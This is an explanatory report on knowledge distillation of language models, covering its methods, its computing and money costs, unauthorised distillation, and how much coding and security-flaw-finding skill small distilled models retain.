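# Distillation and the spread of dual-use AI capabilities: cost, misuse risk and open release

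## What are distillation, compression and specialisation?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the teacher. Developers use distillation to make models that fit on a phone, answer faster or cost less to serve. It can transfer many skills, including writing software and operating tools, which people who break into computer systems want as much as programmers do. Cheap distillation therefore raises the policy question of whether it gives dangerous skills to people who could not otherwise have had them.

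The models discussed here are mostly language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. Given some text, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers little by little so that the model's predictions better match real-world text or, in distillation, the output of the teacher model.

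### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They started from the observation that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain information. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't include that ranking. A student model trained on all the probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

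The trouble is that a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer and leaves the interesting differences close to zero. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a "temperature" *T*, which divides the raw scores *z* before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the normal setting, *T* = 1, this is the standard formula. A higher *T* flattens the distribution. The student then trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

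$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q^{*}\big)$$

Here *p* is the teacher's softened distribution, *q* is the student's at the same temperature, and *q\** is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at temperature 1. The weight α sets the balance between matching the teacher and giving the correct answer, and the best results generally came with much less weight on the correct answer. The factor *T*² offsets the effect of softening, which shrinks the training signal by that factor.

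To see what the first term does, suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student's score | Student, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.576 |
| mug | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.212 |
| piano | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 |

The student gives "cup" a high probability but gives "mug" and "piano" the same probability. Its softened error, before the factor *T*², is 0.886. The lowest possible value is 0.832, which it would reach by matching the teacher exactly. Each training step changes a score in proportion to the gap between the student's and teacher's softened probabilities, so "piano" goes down (the student is 0.122 too high) while "cup" and "mug" go up. An ordinary training sentence ending in "cup" would push "mug" and "piano"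 down by the same amount, since nothing in the sentence distinguishes them.

Distillation can make a small model much more accurate. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' big network made 67 errors, while a smaller "student" network trained the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned from the big network's probabilities at temperature 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After a single correction to how readily it answered "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. These networks are tiny by today's standards, but the result is an early warning that a student may still learn a subject that has been left out of its training material.

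For language models, developers often drop the correct-answer term from the loss. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a paper on a compressed Polish-language model, gives a loss that contains only the term for matching the teacher's softened probabilities. This term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the tea example, the KL divergence is 0.886 minus 0.832, or 0.054, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher.

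### Learning from text, and from the student's own mistakes

To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, the trainer has to see them, which generally requires having the teacher's weights. The other main form of distillation requires neither the probabilities nor the weights. The trainer sends the teacher questions, collects its written answers and trains the student to reproduce them, which is technically possible for anyone with an ordinary account. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this method to 2016 work on sequence-level distillation.

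Text gives a student less information per word than probabilities do. A thousand continuations of the tea sentence would contain about 867 cups, 117 mugs and 16 pianos, so a student could eventually estimate the teacher's distribution from text, but it would need many samples. Text is more useful when it shows how the teacher reached a result, as reasoning traces and trajectories do. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, and a trajectory is the full record of its steps on a task, including the tools it called and what they returned. Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full traces from users. Song and Zheng caution that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style of answering and still lack the underlying competence.

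Both forms can share a weakness. The student is trained on text that it didn't write, but in use it has to continue from its own output. One mistake puts it in a position that no training example covered, where further mistakes are more likely. According to theory that Song and Zheng cite, a small, steady error rate can, in the worst case, produce a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long can have four times the total error. This matters for coding agents, which work through long chains of commands.

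On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student go first. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher then supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point along that attempt, blunders included. If the student takes a wrong turn halfway through a proof, the teacher's own clean solution is no help from there, but the teacher's predictions at that very point may be. (They may also mislead, since a capable model can go astray when it has to continue from an error.) The Chinese company DeepSeek gives its loss in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

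$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher}_i\big)$$

DeepSeek sums over several teachers with weights *w* and computes the result on text the student generates. The divergence is also reversed from the earlier one, so it penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. In the tea example, the penalty comes entirely from the student's probability on "piano". This version again requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a laboratory that owns its teachers or anyone who has downloaded one. A trainer with only text access can still ask the teacher to mark the student's work in words, but this gives a cruder signal.

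### Pruning, quantisation and fine-tuning

Compression means making a model smaller or cheaper to run, and distillation is one way to do it. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, while quantisation keeps every part but stores the numbers less precisely. According to Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), quantisation shrinks the 31-billion-parameter model from 64 gigabytes to 19.2, small enough for a single high-end gaming card, and the 12-billion-parameter model from 24 gigabytes to 7.65.

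Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, either on chosen examples or with rewards for success. It does not shrink the model. It is usually used for specialisation, which concentrates a model's ability on a narrow set of tasks. Fine-tuning overlaps with distillation, because fine-tuning on examples written by another model is text-only distillation.

In practice, developers combine these methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral did so, starting with a model of 24 billion parameters. Its engineers ranked the layers by how much each one amplified the signal passing through it, then kept the highest-ranked layers and narrowed them, which left a network of 14 billion parameters. This pruning damaged the model, so they trained it to match the original's probabilities. They repeated the process to produce a model of 8 billion parameters, and then one of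 3 billion. Fine-tuning followed. One branch was trained to follow instructions, with a stronger Mistral model as teacher. Another was trained on reasoning traces in subjects that included mathematics, coding and tool use, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

Plain fine-tuning on reasoning traces left the 3-billion-parameter model brittle, verbose and prone to endless repetition. Mistral made it more stable by training it on a teacher's probabilities instead. Shrinking also hurt some abilities more than others. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 63.0 on a test of writing short programs, against the original's 71.6, but its score on a trivia test fell from 79.3 to 59.2. Factual recall seems to depend more on model size than programming does, though short programs are relatively easy to write.

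Someone could build a small coding specialist in the same way. They could start with a small model whose weights are available, or prune a larger one, then distil a stronger model's coding answers and trajectories into it, reward it for programs that pass their tests, and quantise the result.

### With permission and without

Laboratories routinely distil their own models. For example, Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of *Gemma 2* (2024) on a larger model's probabilities. In a controlled comparison, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher on the same amount of text. Google then fine-tuned the Gemma 2 models on answers mostly from a larger model and also used on-policy distillation.

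By 2026, the student model was no longer always smaller than its teachers. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten of them into a single model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method with twelve specialists. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), released in September, DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers, some with different architectures from the student's, and put the finished model online for anyone to download. These developers therefore already make strong coding specialists as a step towards a general product.

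All of this is authorised distillation. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading American developers. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an openly released model. Unauthorised distillation breaks the teacher owner's terms of use, which often forbid training a rival on the outputs. The Forum calls this "adversarial" and attributes it to "malicious actors", which conflates breaking the terms with intending harm. A start-up that copies a competitor's coding model to sell a cheaper one breaks the terms but may intend no harm, while a criminal who distils a permissively licensed model may break no terms. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in treating every copy as a security problem. The Forum does concede that each technique on its list has innocent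 uses, which makes detection hard.

### The argument from cheap copies to harm

A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Coding skill is a clear example, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to break in. Developers use safeguards to try to prevent harmful uses while allowing legitimate ones. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, on the computers of whoever hosts it, and include classifiers that screen questions and answers, account monitoring and bans.

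An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People who download it host it themselves, so the outer safeguards apply only if they install them. Researchers judge what a bad actor gains from any model by its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and older models.

The case for worrying about distillation then goes like this:

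1. Distillation is cheap, so many people can afford a capable student who could never have paid to train its teacher.
2. Dangerous skill transfers to the student along with everything else.
3. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer.
4. The student's weights get out, through open release or a leak, and nobody can recall the copies.
5. More people can therefore do serious harm than could before.

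The Frontier Model Forum asserts most of this in its brief. It calls distillation cost-effective, lists coding and tool use among the main targets, and warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of the source model's safety training. The brief offers no measurements, and any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

Training the student may cost little, but collecting enough good answers from the teacher, or hiring people who know how to use them, can be expensive. The Forum notes that the result depends on how many outputs the trainer can obtain and how much computing power is available. The teacher's skill may also fail to transfer, since a student that does well on short exercises could still fail partway through a long intrusion. Safeguards might transfer better than the argument implies, because a teacher that refuses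 dangerous requests produces refusals as training text. Many distilled models also stay on their developer's servers, where safeguards outside the model still work.

The last link is the easiest to assume without checking. Even a cheap, capable and freely available student model without safeguards adds nothing to the danger if the people who would misuse it could already download an equally good undistilled model, or if something other than a lack of skill is holding them back.

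## How much money and computing does distillation save?

A distilled model has four costs: obtaining the teacher's answers, training the student on them, supplying the student's base model, and running the finished model. Published estimates of the saving range from about tenfold to more than two thousandfold, mainly because they include different costs.

### The four costs

The usual measure of computing is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Suppose a teacher with *N_T* parameters writes *D* tokens. A student with *N_S* parameters then trains on them *e* times, having already gone through pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) on *D₀* tokens.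 The total is roughly

$$C \approx \underbrace{2N_T D}_{\text{teacher's answers}} + \underbrace{6N_S D\,e}_{\text{student training}} + \underbrace{6N_S D_0}_{\text{base model}}$$

Running the student adds another 2*N_S* operations per token for as long as anyone uses it.

The two-thousandfold figure leaves out the last term. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), a study by the computer maker Lenovo, examines an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. It estimates that distilling the student took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 622 hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip (GPU). Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2,000 times as many. But the student is that same Qwen3 model with some further training, so anyone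 starting from nothing would have to do both and would save no computing.

Two of their inputs are also wrong. They assumed 750 tokens per training sample, but DeepSeek reports an average of 5,355 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which brings the total to about 4.3 billion tokens instead of 0.6 billion. They also counted all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, although R1 uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models. The two errors nearly cancel. With the corrected inputs and the two to three passes that DeepSeek made over its data, the total comes to between 7 and 9 × 10²⁰.

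The formula underestimates the computing the teacher needs, though. It implies that R1 could write 4.3 billion tokens in about 220 GPU-hours at the speed chips reach in training, but DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to make the data. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, and chips run far below their top speed when a model writes one token at a time.

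### What developers have paid

DeepSeek's six R1 students, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are the best-known case of distillation. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford also used it to build s1, a reasoning model, from a tiny set of examples written by Google's Gemini. Alibaba used what it calls strong-to-weak distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, set out to make coding agents cheaply, and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result.

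| Student | Date | Training material | Reported cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, 8B (from Llama 3.1) | January 2025 | 804,745 samples | $10,000 to make the data | AIME 2024: 10 → 50.4 |
| s1, 32B (from Qwen2.5) | Early 2025 | 1,000 samples | 7 GPU-hours of training | AIME 2024: 26.7 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B (on-policy stage) | May 2025 | Probabilities from larger Qwen3 models | 1,800 GPU-hours | AIME 2024: 55.0 → 74.4 |
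| SERA, 32B (from Qwen3) | January 2026 | Selected from 72,000 trajectories | $2,000 to $9,000 | SWE-bench Verified: 24.4 → 49.5 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from Python software projects. For each one, the model must change the project's code so that the failing tests pass and no others break.

DeepSeek reused the 804,745 samples it had made to train R1, so the only added cost of each student was its further training. Wani and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter student beat an undistilled 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 22.5 on the same competition.

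The s1 team used Gemini to write reasoning traces for about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 of them for difficulty, variety and quality. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the base model probably learned the mathematics in pretraining and learned from the examples to work at length. Some of the gain also came from forcing the model, when it is used, to keep reasoning where it would otherwise stop.

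Alibaba's comparison for Qwen3 is fairer than Lenovo's because it applied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation to the same starting model. The model scored 67.6 after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation produced a higher score in a tenth of the GPU-hours.

SERA also reports savings for coding agents. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method reaches a given score at 1/26 the cost of a reinforcement-learning project that used the same base model, and that it costs 1/57 as much as SWE-smith, an earlier way of making training data. SWE-smith paid about 52 cents per trajectory to use Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. Much of the saving came from using GLM, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead.

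The rest came from dropping the checks. SWE-smith plants a bug in a program, has the teacher fix it and runs the program's tests to see whether the fix worked. Shen and colleagues point the teacher at a random function and tell it vaguely that something there needs improving. The teacher makes a change and writes it up as a request, then tries to reproduce the change from the request alone. The overlap between the two versions is

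$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

where *P₁* and *P₂* are the sets of changed lines in the first and second attempts. Shen and colleagues had planned to keep only the trajectories with a high *r*. When they compared thresholds on up to 7,400 samples, trajectories with no overlap at all trained the student just as well. The student was apparently learning how to find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which a failed attempt also demonstrates. This removes the need for a test suite, and with it a good deal of engineering skill.

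The lower price, $2,000, buys an agent better than the earlier fully open ones, the best of which scored 42.2% under the same conditions. Matching Devstral Small 2, a good open-weight model from Mistral, costs about $9,000. The team could also specialise the agent in a single codebase for $1,300, or 16 cents a trajectory. On Django, a large project, the specialist scored 52.2% and its teacher 51.2%, a difference within the margin of error. On Sphinx, another large project, the specialist scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%.

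When both methods start from the same base model, distillation has cost between a tenth and a twenty-sixth as much as reinforcement learning. That is the saving a developer actually gets, and it is much smaller than two thousandfold.

The 2025 scores are now out of date. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, Wani and colleagues scored the 8-billion-parameter R1 student at 49%. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% at a price of 0.04 cents per question, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). SERA did not stay near the top for long either. Devstral Small 2 already reached 68.0% with a longer context, and models like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have since given anyone with enough hardware a stronger starting point.

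### A worked example

Suppose a small company wants a model that specializes in coding. It buys 800,000 worked solutions of 8,000 tokens each, slightly longer than DeepSeek's coding samples, which averaged 7,436 tokens. It then trains a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on the full set twice. Suppose also that the seller permits this and shows the teacher model's full reasoning, which the leading American companies generally do not.

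| Cost | Assumptions | Operations | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 6.4 billion tokens at $14 per million | – | $89,600 |
| Student training | 1,700 GPU-hours at $2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | $3,400 |
| Base model | 18 trillion tokens; 2.4 million GPU-hours at $2 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| One answer from the student | 8,000 tokens | 5 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 cents |

The $14 is an early-2026 price for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the website Live in the Future, and newer models have different prices. DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, and SERA's $2,000 for 40 GPU-days comes to about $2.08 an hour. The hours are based on each chip performing 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, which is typical of large training runs.

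On these assumptions, the teacher's answers cost 26 times as much as the training. The gap depends heavily on the choice of teacher. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, sold for $0.40 per million tokens, which would reduce the cost of the answers to $2,560. A company that ran an open-weight teacher as cheaply as DeepSeek ran its own would pay about $2.30 per million tokens, or $15,000 in total. Discarding many wrong answers would raise the cost, and keeping only half of the answers would double it.

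The base model dwarfs both. Pretraining it takes about 1,400 times as many operations as training the student, and the company pays nothing for it because Alibaba, Meta or someone else has put the weights online. Most of what makes distillation look cheap is therefore a gift from whoever released the base. (It also means that a law counting only the operations in the last round of training would miss nearly all the computing behind the model.)

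A reasonable guess for the cost of running this student is $2.30 per million tokens, since R1 uses about as many parameters per token as the student has. At that rate, an 8,000-token answer costs just under 2 cents. A quantised model of this size fits on one high-end gaming card, as Google's Gemma 4 does, and someone who owns the card pays for little beyond electricity. But a student that has learned to reason at length saves less, because it writes more tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 6,000 tokens to solve a problem does slightly more computing than a 70-billion-parameter model that solves it in 600.

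None of these figures include staff costs. Ai2's team had one researcher, two engineers, two advisers and 32 GPUs, and its $2,000 figure does not cover the experiments that led to the recipe. Because Ai2 published the code and the trajectories, other groups can skip most of that work.

### When ordinary training is cheaper

Every case so far started with a finished base model. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, asked what happens when the student starts from nothing. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students learning from the teacher's probabilities. They measured each model's error as cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. They found that the student's error follows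 a formula of this form:

$$L_S = L_T + k\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*L_T* is the teacher's error. The other terms give the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets more parameters (*N_S*) or more distillation tokens (*D_S*). *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants that the team fitted to its experiments. The factor *k* stands for a longer expression that grows with the teacher's advantage over what the student could have learned on its own.

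A better teacher therefore has two opposing effects: it lowers *L_T* but raises *k*. Past some point, the second effect outweighs the first and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In this formula, the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's error. The formula predicted students' errors to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

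With enough text and computing, ordinary training always catches up with distillation and usually overtakes it. A model trained on unlimited text can improve up to the limit set by its size, while a distilled model generally stops short of that limit unless its teacher is exactly the right strength. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher for a single use does better to put all the computing into training the student directly.

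A copier easily meets both conditions, because its budget is small and somebody else has already built the teacher. The result explains how distillation can save a copier money without making the first model of its kind any cheaper to produce. It is weaker evidence about models like SERA, because the experiments measured how well a model predicts English web text, and none involved fine-tuning a finished model on reasoning traces or trajectories.

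Shen and colleagues compared two teachers for coding agents, one with 110 billion parameters and one with 357 billion. The weaker teacher trained the student just as well until the training set became large. Someone with a few thousand dollars may therefore lose little by using a second-rank open-weight teacher. If so, keeping copiers away from the best models would do less to stop small projects than large ones.

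### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

In December 2024, DeepSeek put the training cost of V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million, a figure now widely cited in this debate. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, repeats the claim that this was a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. *LLMs4All* compares the $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is 9 to 18 times as much.

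DeepSeek's reported training cost covers a single run. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 55 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, renting them comes to $5.4 million, which leaves almost nothing in the reported cost for salaries, failed experiments or data. R1 then cost a further $294,000, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Commentators often combine the two costs. For example, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, puts R1's training cost at roughly $6 million.

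In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, called the figure misleading in their joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the figure omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models through unauthorised distillation.

The size of that omission depends on what "true cost" means. If it means the price of the answers, the sum is probably small. The agencies say that six Chinese companies together took billions of tokens. At the price in the worked example, 6.4 billion tokens would add less than 2% to the $5.6 million. If "true cost" means the cost of building the teachers, the sum is enormous, but American companies had already spent that money on their own products. An estimate of what a copier has to pay should exclude that spending, as Busbridge and colleagues do when a teacher has other uses, but an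 estimate of the cost of producing such a model with no one to copy should include it.

The agencies' list of teacher models includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time for V3's training, but also Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out after DeepSeek had published both V3 and the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek may have used these three for later versions, but they cannot have made the original run cheaper. Even the Just Security article, which presents the copying as fact, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a given campaign yields. The $5.6 million is believable as the cost of renting computing power for one run, but it is a bad guide to what a newcomer would need to spend, with or without distillation.

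### Other reasons why AI gets cheaper

AI prices are also falling for reasons unrelated to copying. Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company whose model has a new ability can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall would then come from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper computing.

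None of the five tests measures coding. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study that includes software engineering, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. It cites other estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some levels of performance, so 13-fold is best treated as a rough average.

Neither study isolates the effect of distillation. It contributes because small distilled models can replace large ones, but better chips, better training methods and price competition also lower prices. The saving that distillation offers over reinforcement learning, between 10 and 26 times, is about what one or two years of falling prices bring anyway, though the first applies to training models and the second to using them.

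According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. If the same holds for coding, a person who spends thousands of dollars distilling a small specialist model mostly gains a head start, perhaps of a year, over someone who waits for the next free model. Distillation may have a bigger effect through the companies that release those free models, since many of them distil too.

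## How much coding and tool-use skill reaches the smaller model?

A small student model can learn to use tools from a few thousand of its teacher's worked examples. On some narrow security tasks, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters perform about as well as models many times their size, but they fall behind when a task takes many steps or requires knowledge they lack. Published scores are not always comparable, because in some tests the model is given the few lines of code that contain a flaw, while in others it has to search a whole project.

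### From a bug fix to a training example

An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, such as a file search or a program that runs code. To distil one, the trainer sets the teacher a task and records everything it does. Suppose a user complains that a small statistics program crashes on the average of an empty list. The teacher's trajectory might look like this:

| Step | The teacher's reasoning and command | Result from the computer |
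|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crash must come from the averaging function. Search the project for "average". | Found in `stats.py`, line 12 |
| 2 | Read it before changing anything. Open `stats.py`. | `return sum(xs) / len(xs)` |
| 3 | An empty list has length zero, so this probably divides by zero. Run `average([])` to check. | Error: division by zero |
| 4 | Handle the empty list separately. Add `if not xs: return None`. | File saved |
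| 5 | Make sure nothing else broke. Run the tests. | 15 tests passed |

The tests pass, so the trainer keeps the trajectory. Had they failed, most trainers would have thrown it away. A script then joins the complaint and the five steps into one long text, and the student practises predicting each token from the ones before it. Only the middle column counts towards the student's error, which Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write in roughly this form:

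$$L = -\sum_t \log q\big(r_t, a_t \mid x,\; h_t\big)$$

Here *x* is the task, *r* and *a* are the reasoning and the command (or action) at step *t*, *h* is the record of all earlier steps and their results, and *q* is the student's probability. The results appear only in *h*, so the student receives them as input but is never trained to generate them. In real use the computer supplies them. A student trained to generate results might output "15 tests passed" instead of running the tests.

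One bug fix therefore gives the student model five small examples of choosing the next step, such as searching for the function after a complaint or reading the file after finding it. The student may never encounter this bug again, but it will often need to search, read, check, edit and test in roughly that order.

### How small can the student be?

Kang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and let it run Python code and search a copy of Wikipedia. It attempted 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems once each, and the team kept the trajectories that ended in a right answer. They then trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four GPUs. For comparison, they also trained the same students on the teacher's written reasoning, without tools. These are the average scores on eight tests:

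| Student | With tools, before training | Trained on written reasoning | Trained on trajectories | Trajectories plus two aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

The teacher scored 46.0 with tools and 39.5 without. One of the aids improves the teacher's trajectories by starting each with the first step of the teacher's ordinary, more careful reasoning. The other applies when the student is in use. At every step, the student drafts eight commands, drops those that fail to run, and picks one that gives the most common result among the rest.

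Students trained on trajectories outscored those trained on written reasoning at every size, and a 3-billion-parameter student with tools outscored a 7-billion-parameter student without them. But the gain shrinks as the student grows. Before training, the smallest models could hardly write a command that ran, while the largest already managed fairly well, so much of what the small ones learned was how to operate the tools at all. Kang and colleagues say that the method doesn't directly improve a student's core reasoning. On the mathematics test closest to the training problems, the 7-billion-parameter student scored lower with tools (67.8) than without (72.6).

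These students mostly used code for calculation, in tasks of at most five steps. The SERA project from January 2026 is a better guide to real software work. Its 32-billion-parameter student, more than four times the size of Kang and colleagues' largest, roughly doubled its score on genuine bug reports.

### Specialised models that look for security flaws

Because finding flaws is a dual-use skill, small models built for defence give a fair idea of what a small model could do for an intruder. They have taken very different tests:

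| Model | Parameters | What the test supplied | Did the model have to search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (Cisco) | 8B | Exam questions and written descriptions of flaws | No, there was no code |
| VulnLLM-R (university researchers) | 7B | The relevant code or, in project tests, every function in turn | Only for extra context |
| Antares (Cisco) | 0.35B and 1B | A type of flaw and a whole project | Yes |
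| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (Microsoft) | 5B active | A description of the flaw to reproduce | Partly |
| Small general models (tests by the start-up AISLE) | 3.6B active and up | One function or, later, every file in turn | No |

("Active" parameters are those that the model uses for any one token.)

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of distilled security skill. The team gave code samples to two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which served as teachers. Each teacher had eight tries at saying whether the code was flawed and how, and the team kept the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. Where every try failed, the team wrote rules for analysing that type of flaw, 73 in all, and asked the teachers again with the rules provided. This produced about 30% more usable training data. The team then trained the smaller model on the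 reasoning without showing it the rules.

When the test supplied the relevant code, the student identified flaws better than both of its teachers and two leading commercial models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student could beat its teachers because it learned only from their correct answers and the rules added knowledge the teachers lacked. Part of its skill therefore came from the people who labelled the code and wrote the rules.

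The filtering seems to matter more here than it did for SERA, whose student models learned as well from failed attempts as from successful ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that a base model has already been trained on plenty of ordinary programming, so it mostly needs to learn how to proceed, but has too little security knowledge to learn well from wrong answers. This is plausible, though their experiment added the filtering and the rules together and can't separate the two effects. If they are right, a specialized security model is more expensive to build than a general coding agent because it requires checked answers or expert help.

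For whole projects, a separate program listed every function that outside input could reach and showed each one to VulnLLM-R, along with some of the code leading up to it. The model could ask for other functions by name, which it learned to do from o3's trajectories. On five well-known projects modified for a competition, it found about as many of the flaws as o3 and Claude did, with fewer false alarms. False alarms matter here because a model that flags more than half of all functions will hit many real flaws by luck, and in one project Claude flagged 1,834 of 3,347. VulnLLM-R also found 15 previously unknown flaws in five live projects, though the separate program chose which functions it checked.

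Cisco's Foundation-Sec models have not shown this kind of skill, since their tests contain no code to search. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning version, which learned from about two million examples that the team generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 75.3% at matching published descriptions of flaws to their categories, against 72.8% for GPT-5. On threat questions that take several steps of reasoning, it scored 41.1%, against GPT-5's 64.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, beat it on all four tests of broad security knowledge. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports that specialising also slightly reduced the underlying model's general knowledge, lowering its score on a standard exam from 61.7% to 59.3%.

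Antares, which Cisco released in July 2026, does have to search. In the task *Antares* (2026) describes, the model receives a category of weakness, a generic description of it and a terminal in which it can read files but not change them. It searches, reads and adjusts its approach until it names the files it suspects or runs out of turns. Cisco says that the family outperformed a dozen larger models on 500 such tasks, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the models Cisco tested. This is the best evidence so far that a model small enough for a laptop can learn to navigate unfamiliar code. But Cisco designed both the model and the benchmark, the model knows what type of flaw to look for, and naming the right file is well short of explaining the flaw.

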